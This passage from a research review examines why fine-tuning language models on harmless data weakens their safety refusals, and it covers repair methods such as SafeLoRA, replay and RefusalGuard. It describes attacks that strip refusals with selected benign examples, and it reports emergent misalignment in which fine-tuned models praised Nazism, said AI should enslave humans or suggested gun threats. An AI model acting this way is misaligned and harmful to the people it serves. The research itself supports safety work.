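| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8k rose by 22 points, while its harmful answers rose from about 94 to about 128 out of 1,840. The study's error bands cover different LoRA settings rather than different seeds, so the rise in harmful answers could be due to chance.

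Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why harm falls in later epochs. The fall does not necessarily mean that the models refuse more often, because Llama Guard also accepts answers that comply in a harmless way. When they scored the Alpaca models with the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures only compliance, the rates were generally higher than with Llama Guard. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with harm falling and compliance rising overall. This may explain part of the disagreement with Fraser and colleagues, who used the compliance judge and found that scores rose or stayed high in later epochs. The two teams also used different learning rates and probably different versions of the models.

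### Broken answers that look unsafe

The two very high figures for ARC are mostly a measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models began to answer everything that way, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In one example from a Llama model trained on BoolQ, the user asked for help destroying evidence of a crime and the model replied "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe, although it neither helped the user nor refused the request.

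To detect such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers, measured by a separate language model. Incoherent text has high perplexity, and for Qwen-3-4B, judged harm tended to rise with perplexity. Alternatively, testers can write the safety test in the format of the new task, for example as multiple-choice questions. A hospital that trains its assistant to reply with only a dose would need a safety test suited to that format, because a standard test might reveal little about how the assistant behaves in use.

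The choice of safety questions can reverse a result. After GSM8k training, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 unambiguously harmful requests from another benchmark. Other teams report larger safety losses from the same mathematics data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial degradation in Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attack success nearly quadrupled in standard models but barely rose in models whose developers had built safety into pretraining. The starting rate was low, so a small absolute increase can produce a large ratio.

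Fine-tuning on Alpaca has also done less damage to safety in some newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen assistants on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and average harm stayed near the starting level. On one benchmark, the models scored 1.00 to 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The researchers also showed that an attacker can construct harmless-looking examples that weaken the same models much more.

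### Which examples and settings do the damage

Examples in the same dataset can differ greatly in their effects on safety, which the dataset's average effect doesn't show. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that pushed a model's weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones. Training on 100 of them raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the lowest risk scores left models safer than they had been before. Dosing guidelines contain many lists and numbers, so the hospital has reason to test its own data.

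Hsiung and colleagues studied a different relationship, between the new data and the data that originally taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so they built their own assistants from two Llama 2 models. They began with 7,774 harmful prompts, each with a safe response. To compare a safety example z with a new training example z′, they took the model's internal list of numbers at the end of each, f(z) and f(z′), and computed

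similarity = f(z) · f(z′) / (‖f(z)‖ ‖f(z′)‖)

which is higher when the two lists point in similar directions. They then taught refusal with the safety examples most similar to the planned fine-tuning data, with the least similar ones, or with a random selection. Afterwards they fine-tuned the assistants on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

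| Model, number of safety examples, new data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, 1,000, Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 13B, 5,000, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, 1,000, Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 7B, 5,000, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, 1,000, SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, 5,000, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
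| 13B, 1,000, SAMSum | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar examples gave the safest model in all eight rows, by up to 10.3 points over the most similar ones. If the order were random and the rows independent, the probability of this would be (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600. But in three of the four Alpaca rows, randomly selected examples gave a less safe model than the most similar ones, so harm does not simply increase with similarity.

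The amount of safety data also mattered. With all 7,774 examples, 32.3% of the smaller model's answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a lower rate than with any selection of 5,000 but still up from 3.3% before the fine-tuning. The practical advice is for companies that offer fine-tuning. They could compare a customer's data with their own safety data and choose a suitable model, but the hospital cannot make that comparison.

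Whoever fine-tunes a model can usually choose the learning rate, at least if the model is open. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three assistants on seven tasks, including medical exam questions, at two learning rates. The higher rate generally improved accuracy on the task but reduced safety more. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) likewise found more harm at rates above 0.00005 and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution. However, a low rate also teaches the model less, so an update may preserve refusals but fail to teach new facts such as a changed drug dose.

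Developers can also mix examples of refusal into the new data, but the effect depends heavily on the quality of those examples. When Qi and colleagues added 500 refusal examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before training. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate from 20.2% to 7.5%. Random examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%, which they attribute to noisy examples in that dataset. When the task data were the medical questions, adding the BeaverTails examples raised the rate from 14.9% to 78.4%.

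### SafeLoRA

Another approach leaves the data alone and corrects the weights after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assumed that the difference between a model before and after its post-training contains the changes that make it safe. For each layer to which LoRA adds matrices, they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

where W_aligned comes from the finished assistant and W_unaligned from the version before post-training. From this they build a second matrix

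C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the fine-tuning update is ΔW = BA, then CΔW is a filtered version of it. The filter gives more weight to directions in which post-training had changed the model strongly and less to the others. The method then measures the similarity between ΔW and CΔW, in the same way as for the lists above. If it falls below a chosen threshold, CΔW replaces the original update. Otherwise the layer keeps its update unchanged.

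Suppose a layer had only two weights, and post-training had changed the first by 1 and the second by 0. The filter would then keep the first part of any update and remove the second. An update of (1, 4) would become (1, 0), and the similarity between the two is 1/√17, or about 0.24. This is below 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the method would replace the update with (1, 0). An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to its filtered version, so the method would leave it unchanged, including the 4.

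The SafeLoRA correction needs no extra data or training. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with ordinary LoRA, attack success reached 86.7%, and SafeLoRA reduced it to 6.7%. The 86.7% figure exaggerates the danger because they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4 rated the same answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. For Llama 3, they found that fine-tuning on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised attack success by only about 3%, so there was little to correct.

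Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on their four models, and the results varied. On GSM8k, it cut the harm rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The safest checkpoint reached 2.5%, but its accuracy was 19 points lower. The smallest Llama lost 8 points of accuracy on Science10k even at its most accurate checkpoint. Qwen-3-4B became safer and more accurate on GSM8k, while Qwen-3-8B became less accurate and more harmful on Science10k.

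The way the filter works may explain these losses of accuracy. V contains everything that post-training changed, including conversational style and instruction following, and a useful new fact may not lie in the same directions. The method also requires both versions of the weights, so customers cannot apply it to a closed commercial model.

### Large commercial models

There is little evidence on commercial models, and the original GPT-3.5 Turbo result is three years old. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini and found that it became safer on average, although scores varied widely between seeds. OpenAI's training log recorded a check against its usage policies before the company released each fine-tuned model to the customer. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also added protections during or after training, so the result cannot separate the effect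 of the customer's data from that of OpenAI's safeguards. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers were still more toxic than any from the original model, including a threat of violence.

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reported that fine-tuning on specially prepared harmless examples weakened the safety of three closed commercial models despite the companies' moderation. Because the examples were designed as an attack, the result provides little evidence about what happens when a customer uploads ordinary questions and answers.

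### Instruction data as a stand-in for new knowledge

None of these experiments was designed to teach a model about events after its cutoff. Alpaca and Dolly teach a way of responding, and the other datasets mostly teach a task. The medical questions that Zhang and colleagues used and the science questions in Science10k are closest to the hospital's update, but both are sets of exam questions rather than revised facts.

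The difference could make the measured losses too high or too low. Every Alpaca example shows an assistant doing what a user asks, which may weaken refusal. A revised guideline in plain text contains no such exchange, so training on it might do less harm. But teaching facts reliably takes many rewordings of the source, and an update of that size could change the weights much more than one epoch of Alpaca.

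The results apply most directly to the hospital's plan to train a finished assistant on a few hundred questions with correct answers, because the format is the same. They apply less well to continued pretraining before post-training. With repeated updates, the loss of refusal might build up even if forgetting of general knowledge does not. *SafeAnchor* (2026) proposes a method to prevent safety from eroding over successive adaptations to new domains.

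For now, the hospital would have to measure the effect itself. It could train several copies with different seeds, test each on the revised doses and on harmful requests, and have staff read a sample of the answers. This would show whether the assistant had learned the 20 mg limit and still refused harmful requests. It would not detect a broader change in the assistant's character, which narrow training can also cause.

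## Studies of model internals and the repairs they suggest

An assistant that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data can usually still answer science questions. Pretraining gave it its knowledge, including knowledge of how crimes work, and post-training added a habit of declining certain requests. Fine-tuning can weaken the habit and leave most of the knowledge in place. Researchers who study model internals broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what the habit consists of and why it breaks so easily, and their explanations lead to different repairs.

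### Four explanations for the loss

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually continues as help. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little beyond the first few words of its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) developed this explanation with Llama 2 and Gemma models. It proposes a remedy that limits how much fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the early tokens.

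*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured, token by token, how strongly safety training suppressed 200 unsafe answers. Ordinary preference training had an average effect of 3.3 on the paper's scale between tokens 20 and 100, so the protection extended past the first words. A staged training order raised the average to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to attackers who write the start of the model's answer.

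Models seem to carry a strong internal signal that an answer is harmful even when they keep writing it instead of refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers at different points by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that marker. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished it from a harmless one.

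Other researchers describe refusal as a direction inside the model. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space controls refusal. Later work replaced the single direction with a cone, which contains every combination

α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, with each αⱼ ≥ 0

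where b₁ to bₖ are a few directions linked to refusal. *RefusalGuard* tracked this cone while Llama-3.1-8B underwent standard fine-tuning. The strength with which harmful prompts activated the refusal directions fell to 68% of its original value, and attack success rose from 7% to 41%. The directions themselves also rotated away from their original positions.

The gradient explanation concerns the direction in which each training example pushes the weights, called the example's gradient. If that direction opposes the one that would preserve refusal, learning the example partly undoes the safety training. This would explain how He and colleagues did so much damage with 100 selected harmless examples. The explanation also implies that a dataset without such conflicts should be safe to train on.

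According to the elasticity explanation, a fine-tuned model springs back towards its pretrained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarize the theory as

force ∝ |D| × ΔKL

where |D| is the size of a training dataset and ΔKL is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. If the pretraining text is a million times larger than the safety data, the same change in distance counts a million times more. In their own experiments, the harmless examples that damaged safety most also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained version. That fits the theory, but it does not show that the size of the pretraining data causes the pull.

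*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* offers some evidence that harmless fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training. During such fine-tuning, the weights of three models moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. They barely moved along a "safety direction", though simply reversing safety training should have moved them backwards along it. However, the researchers obtained that direction by giving finished assistants extra safety training, so it may differ from the path of the original post-training.

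Several of these explanations could be true at once. For instance, a pull towards the pretrained model might appear as conflicting gradients during training and as a different opening word afterwards.

### What 100 harmless examples changed

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pretrained model already represents harmful content internally, and that post-training mainly teaches routing, which connects those representations to refusal near the output. On this view, fine-tuning then breaks the connection but leaves the representations intact.

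They tested the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B assistants as released, and made two safer versions of each, one trained on 256 further safety examples and the other on about 10,000. They then trained every weight on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. The table gives, as percentages, attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects with four options per question.

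| Model | Attack success, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2, 75.4 | 68.6, 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0, 85.7 | 66.5, 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0, 59.6 | 63.1, 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3, 63.6 | 74.3, 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0, 72.4 | 74.0, 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0, 67.5 | 73.7, 68.7 |

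Training on 100 Dolly examples gave similar attack success rates, from 64.5% to 79.6%. The extra safety training brought no lasting protection.

The claim that knowledge survived fits Qwen better than Llama. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the released Llama's lead over guessing shrank by nearly a third, from about 44 points to 30. After 5,000 examples, the three Llama versions scored between 27.6% and 30.6%, close to guessing. By contrast, the continued pretraining by Öncel and colleagues barely changed general ability. The 85.7% figure therefore comes from much harsher training than a careful developer would use, and a hospital that tested the resulting model on medical questions would probably reject it.

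Guo and colleagues next looked for the weights on which refusal depends. For each harmful prompt, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal. It records how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower that probability. The Fisher matrix multiplies each gradient by itself and averages the results over N prompts:

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

In plain terms, F is a map of sensitivity. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the model's behaviour on these prompts shifts by approximately

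½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

so some directions of change matter much more than others. The top eigenvalue of F, written λ, is the sensitivity in the worst direction, and Guo and colleagues call it sharpness. A step of length s in that direction causes a shift of ½λs². With invented numbers, λ = 2 and s = 0.1 give a shift of 0.01. If sharpness then rises 11.2 times, the same step causes a shift of 0.112.

Before any fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusal was unusually concentrated, with the strongest direction in each part of the network accounting for 49% of it on average, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety training lowered the sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude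 that fine-tuning makes the pathway for refusal fragile near the output and leaves the pathway for ordinary knowledge largely intact.

The way sharpness is measured may account for part of this contrast. If a model gives a refusal word probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that word's score is 1 − p. The square of this gradient is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.49 when p is 0.3. Measured sharpness therefore tends to rise whenever refusal becomes less likely, whatever the cause. This could also explain why safety training lowered sharpness. But a lower refusal probability alone should raise sharpness in every layer, and sharpness fell in the middle layers, so its concentration near the output still needs another explanation.

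The next test looked at the model's computation. Guo and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into scores for possible first words, then subtracted the best score of any compliance word from the best score of any refusal word:

margin = max(refusal scores) − max(compliance scores)

A positive margin means that the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. If "I'm" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 9, the margin is 3. In the safer Llama, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through those layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

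To find the layer responsible, they copied the safer model's hidden state into the fine-tuned model at one layer and measured how much of the original margin came back:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safer model's margin − fine-tuned margin)

Copying the safer model's state at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse swap made the safer model's margin negative. Only a simple conversion separates the final hidden state from the word scores, so this swap would produce a result near 100% for almost any change in a model's first word. The weaker effects at earlier layers are better evidence of where the damage occurred. If it had occurred early, copying the safer model's state into a middle layer should have repaired most of it.

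*RefusalGuard* found the greatest disturbance in a different place, layer 16, which was the middle of the five layers it measured, but it did not measure the network's last layers. Its results also suggest that the internal signal for refusal weakens, while Guo and colleagues found that the signal persists but is overridden by a stronger one. The two studies used different measurements, and *RefusalGuard* mostly studied training on ten harmful examples, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Both the margin and the patching tests cover only the first word of an answer, so their results are compatible with the idea that safety is shallow.

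### Random and low-conflict examples

If conflicting gradients caused the loss of refusal, fine-tuning on low-conflict examples should prevent it. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples with two published methods and fine-tuned the three Llama versions on the 100 lowest-conflict examples from each ranking. Average attack success was 54% with one ranking and 66% with the other, compared with 74% for random examples. They describe the damage as comparable, which is imprecise, because one model's rate was 83% with random examples and 54% with low-conflict ones. But even the less harmful selection caused most of the damage that random examples did.

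The likely reason is that all these examples teach the model to start its answer the same way. An Alpaca answer on any subject begins by doing what the user asked, so training on it raises the scores of compliance words. If refusal depends on refusal words scoring only slightly higher, this general increase is enough to undo it. The rankings also describe the gradients at the start of training, and these change as the weights do. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is, but damage can occur without it.

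*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* casts further doubt on the rankings. It divided examples into five groups of 1,000 by predicted risk and trained a separate model on each. If a ranking is good, attack success should fall steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. One gradient ranking showed this pattern in one of six tests, and another in none.

The choice of examples still mattered greatly in the same experiments. The researchers devised a score that compares the direction in which an example moves the model with the directions of harmful training and safety training. The score ranked the groups of examples correctly in 10 of 12 tests. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the attack success rate ranged from 71.3% with the riskiest group to 2.6% with the safest. These runs used LoRA, whereas Guo and colleagues trained every weight. Harsh training may do so much general damage that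 the differences between examples hardly show.

### Restoring and replaying safety examples

A broken connection should be easier to repair than lost knowledge, and Guo and colleagues found that it was. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without retraining, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

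These results do not show that the model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An assistant that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of 0%, and the exams that Guo and colleagues used to check for side effects do not measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues had the same problem in a control experiment that used refusals as training answers, with a single wording in one training set and 154 in the other. They reported that they could not tell whether the model had stayed safe or had "lost the capacity to respond selectively".

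A developer can also try to preserve a model's safety training during the update, instead of repairing the model afterwards. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing earlier ones. They first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts along with 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems. The replay methods, which reuse earlier examples during later training, used 250 of the safety examples.

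| Method | How it works | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for refusal | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the changes from safety and mathematics training afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| LwF | Keeps hidden states on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
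| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| DER | Replays safety examples with the safe model's original scores | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh | Replays safety examples with a brief unlearning step | 0.2% | 22.0% |

DER, or dark experience replay, adds a second term to the training error:

error = error on the new task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored harmful prompt, z is the list of word scores the safe model gave before the update, and f(x) is the list the model gives now. The weight λ, unrelated to the eigenvalue above, sets how strongly training keeps the new scores close to the old ones.

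A-GEM comes close to testing the gradient explanation directly. Suppose the mathematics gradient is (3, −2) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). The second coordinates conflict, so A-GEM drops the −2 and trains with (3, 0). It repeats this check throughout training, which may be why it succeeded where a single ranking of the examples failed. The result suggests that conflict between gradients matters more than the tests by Guo and colleagues imply, provided the training program measures it as the weights change.

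Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses the Fisher matrix to decide which weights to protect, did worst of the six. One possible reason is that it considers each weight separately, so it cannot represent a sensitive direction that runs across many weights. It also measures sensitivity before the update, which is when safety training has made refusal look least sensitive, according to Guo and colleagues.

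Replay increases over-refusal. In a harder version of the experiment, in which a tenth of the new examples were harmful, the model trained with DER on mathematics refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Cutting the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The quality of the safety examples matters more than their number. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3 8B's average attack success from 20.2% to 59.2%. They also compared the model's own answer to each harmful prompt with the recommended refusal, and kept the examples with the largest gap in an internal measure of refusal. The same number of examples chosen this way gave an average attack success of 13.7%, and choosing from the cleaner Aegis dataset gave 4.3%. On medical exam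 questions, the method reduced attack success to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

### LoRA and flat-minimum training

If refusal fails because the weights move too far in a sensitive direction, restricting their movement should help. LoRA does this by design. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. At each step, ASAM finds the small change that would raise the error most, then trains the model to do well even after that change. The table gives attack success after training on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples.

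| Llama version | All weights | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.3%, 68.5% | 2.4%, 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 85.7%, 74.8% | 77.6%, 67.3% | 24.5%, 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6%, 67.6% | 42.1%, 49.4% | 11.0%, 31.2% |

LoRA protected much better than ASAM, but its protection was far weaker after 5,000 examples. For Qwen, LoRA kept attack success at or below 21.2% in every case. It also preserved general knowledge, and Llama's MMLU accuracy stayed above 63% even after 5,000 examples. ASAM may have helped less because it flattens the error on the new task and does not account for refusal.

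Guo and colleagues compared the models on general knowledge and safety but did not test how well each had learned the Alpaca material. LoRA's excellent result after 100 examples may have come partly from the model not changing much.

### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues kept LoRA and removed the examples most likely to do harm. They measured each example's gradient norm, the overall size of its push on the weights:

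G = ‖∇L‖

where L is the model's error on that example. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low error, then keeps a fifth of each batch, choosing those whose G is closest to the median. They trained three assistants in turn on general instructions, mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, and averaged the results over all four stages.

| Attack success | All examples | Random fifth | Median-gradient fifth | Lowest-gradient fifth |
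|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The results with the random fifth show that less training explains only part of the improvement. Average task accuracy with the median examples was about the same as with all examples for Llama and higher for both Qwen models. The lowest-gradient examples were the safest, but task accuracy with them was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, lowered attack success on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%.

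The high-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, which clashed with the assistants' wordy style. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* warns that raw gradient scores tend to select short answers whether or not those answers do more damage. Bach and colleagues measured a large benefit, but gradient size may work well only where short answers happen to be the harmful ones.

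### Protecting the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* is also a training method. It freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to the hidden states instead. Before training, it finds the refusal directions in the original assistant, and during training it adds a penalty

λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h is a hidden state, h′ is the edited version, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If an edit is (0.3, 2) and the first coordinate is the refusal direction, the penalty is 0.09λ. The method leaves the 2 alone, so the model can still change a great deal in other directions.

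When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on medical exam questions, attack success on three tests was 33% to 38% with LoRA and 4.0% to 5.2% with *RefusalGuard*. Accuracy on the questions was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with *RefusalGuard*. Training on mathematics or general instructions gave similar results. A separate comparison varied only the penalty weight, λ. Attack success was 41% without the penalty, 12% with a λ of 0.1 and 7% with a λ of 0.5. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point at 0.1 and about three points at 0.5. The protection therefore comes from the penalty itself, not from editing hidden states instead of weights.

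Unlike SafeLoRA, this method acts while the model learns, but customers of closed commercial models cannot use it either.

### Small updates and new facts

Many of these results suggest keeping updates small, but teaching new facts usually takes large ones. By Han and colleagues' estimate, the hospital's manual would take about 20 million tokens. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, larger datasets moved the weights further towards the harmful direction. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from near 5 to 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, and to −0.3 after 50,000.

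Moderate updates may be fairly safe. When the same model was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first and fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. Researchers use the term "safety basin" for the region in which a model's weights can change without much loss of safety. Training on the hospital's few hundred questions might keep its assistant inside the basin, especially with LoRA, but training on 20 million tokens might not.

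However, the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Clipping the updates helped little, while A-GEM and *RefusalGuard*, which allowed large changes in directions that did not affect refusal, lost only two or three points of accuracy. If new facts and refusal depend on mostly different directions, a model could learn many facts safely. None of these teams tested this with facts from after a model's cutoff. Their tasks were mostly mathematics, exam questions and general instructions, which draw largely on abilities the models already had.

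Sample selection looks especially unsuitable for revised facts. If an assistant gives high probability to 40 mg, its error is large on an example whose answer is 20 mg, and a large error usually produces a large gradient. The filter would therefore tend to discard the examples the hospital needs. The filter could work better for the rest of the training text, such as general questions about the guidelines.

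Replay suits the hospital better if its assistant is an open model. DER requires harmful prompts and the original assistant's scores on them, which the hospital could record before the update without the developer's private safety data. The hospital would also have to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about the lethal dose of a painkiller, and check that the updated assistant still answers them. A developer who can repeat post-training could also add the new text before that stage.

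## Experiments on whether an update changes a model's values

The hospital's updated assistant could pass every refusal test and still give worse advice than before. Suppose a manager asks how to handle a dosing error that the patient hasn't noticed. Before the update, the assistant recommends telling the patient. Afterwards, it recommends keeping quiet, but it still refuses to explain how to poison someone. An update could also have the opposite effect, so that the assistant explains how to poison someone but still recommends telling the patient about the error.

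In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model generally kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave malicious or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad change. The loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a model's values have changed.

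### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues call the first pattern emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. They first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

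The team picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, so the rate on those questions is higher than it would be on a more typical set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The control experiments suggest why the training had this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. An assistant can still be honest when it supplies a flaw on request, but it harms the user when it inserts one without telling them.

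An ordinary knowledge update looks nothing like this. The hospital's examples would show an assistant giving correct doses to people who want them. The cases would be more similar if the hospital accidentally trained its assistant on outdated doses, since it would then be teaching bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. However, that advice was written to be harmful, and an honest mistake may not have the same effect. In another experiment they cite, training on incorrect answers written by people did cause broad misalignment, but the model also gave incoherent answers.

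### Which models it affects, and when

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. They measured the difference between these two versions of each model, which removes the general effects of fine-tuning.

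The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all four models it tested, which is consistent with this pattern because all four were large.

Small models can still be affected by other kinds of harmful data. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. When only 10% of the examples were harmful, the score was 39.1. The 39.1 figure is uncertain because the paper reports the same score and margin of error for a different experiment. Each score reflects the worst of three answers.

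Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout 40 training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, before its values measurably changed. In five of the seven affected runs, an early copy kept at least 90% of the new skill without significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose coding skill kept improving while its misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training error.

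Early stopping may also hide part of the change. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping is an easy precaution, but developers who use it still have to test the copy they keep.

The usual explanation is that a pretrained model can already imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning makes one of them more likely. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model without post-training, so the cause can't be something peculiar to post-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the original model's internal state on a test question helped predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be, which also points to the original model as a source of the behavior.

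### Harmless-looking data with side effects

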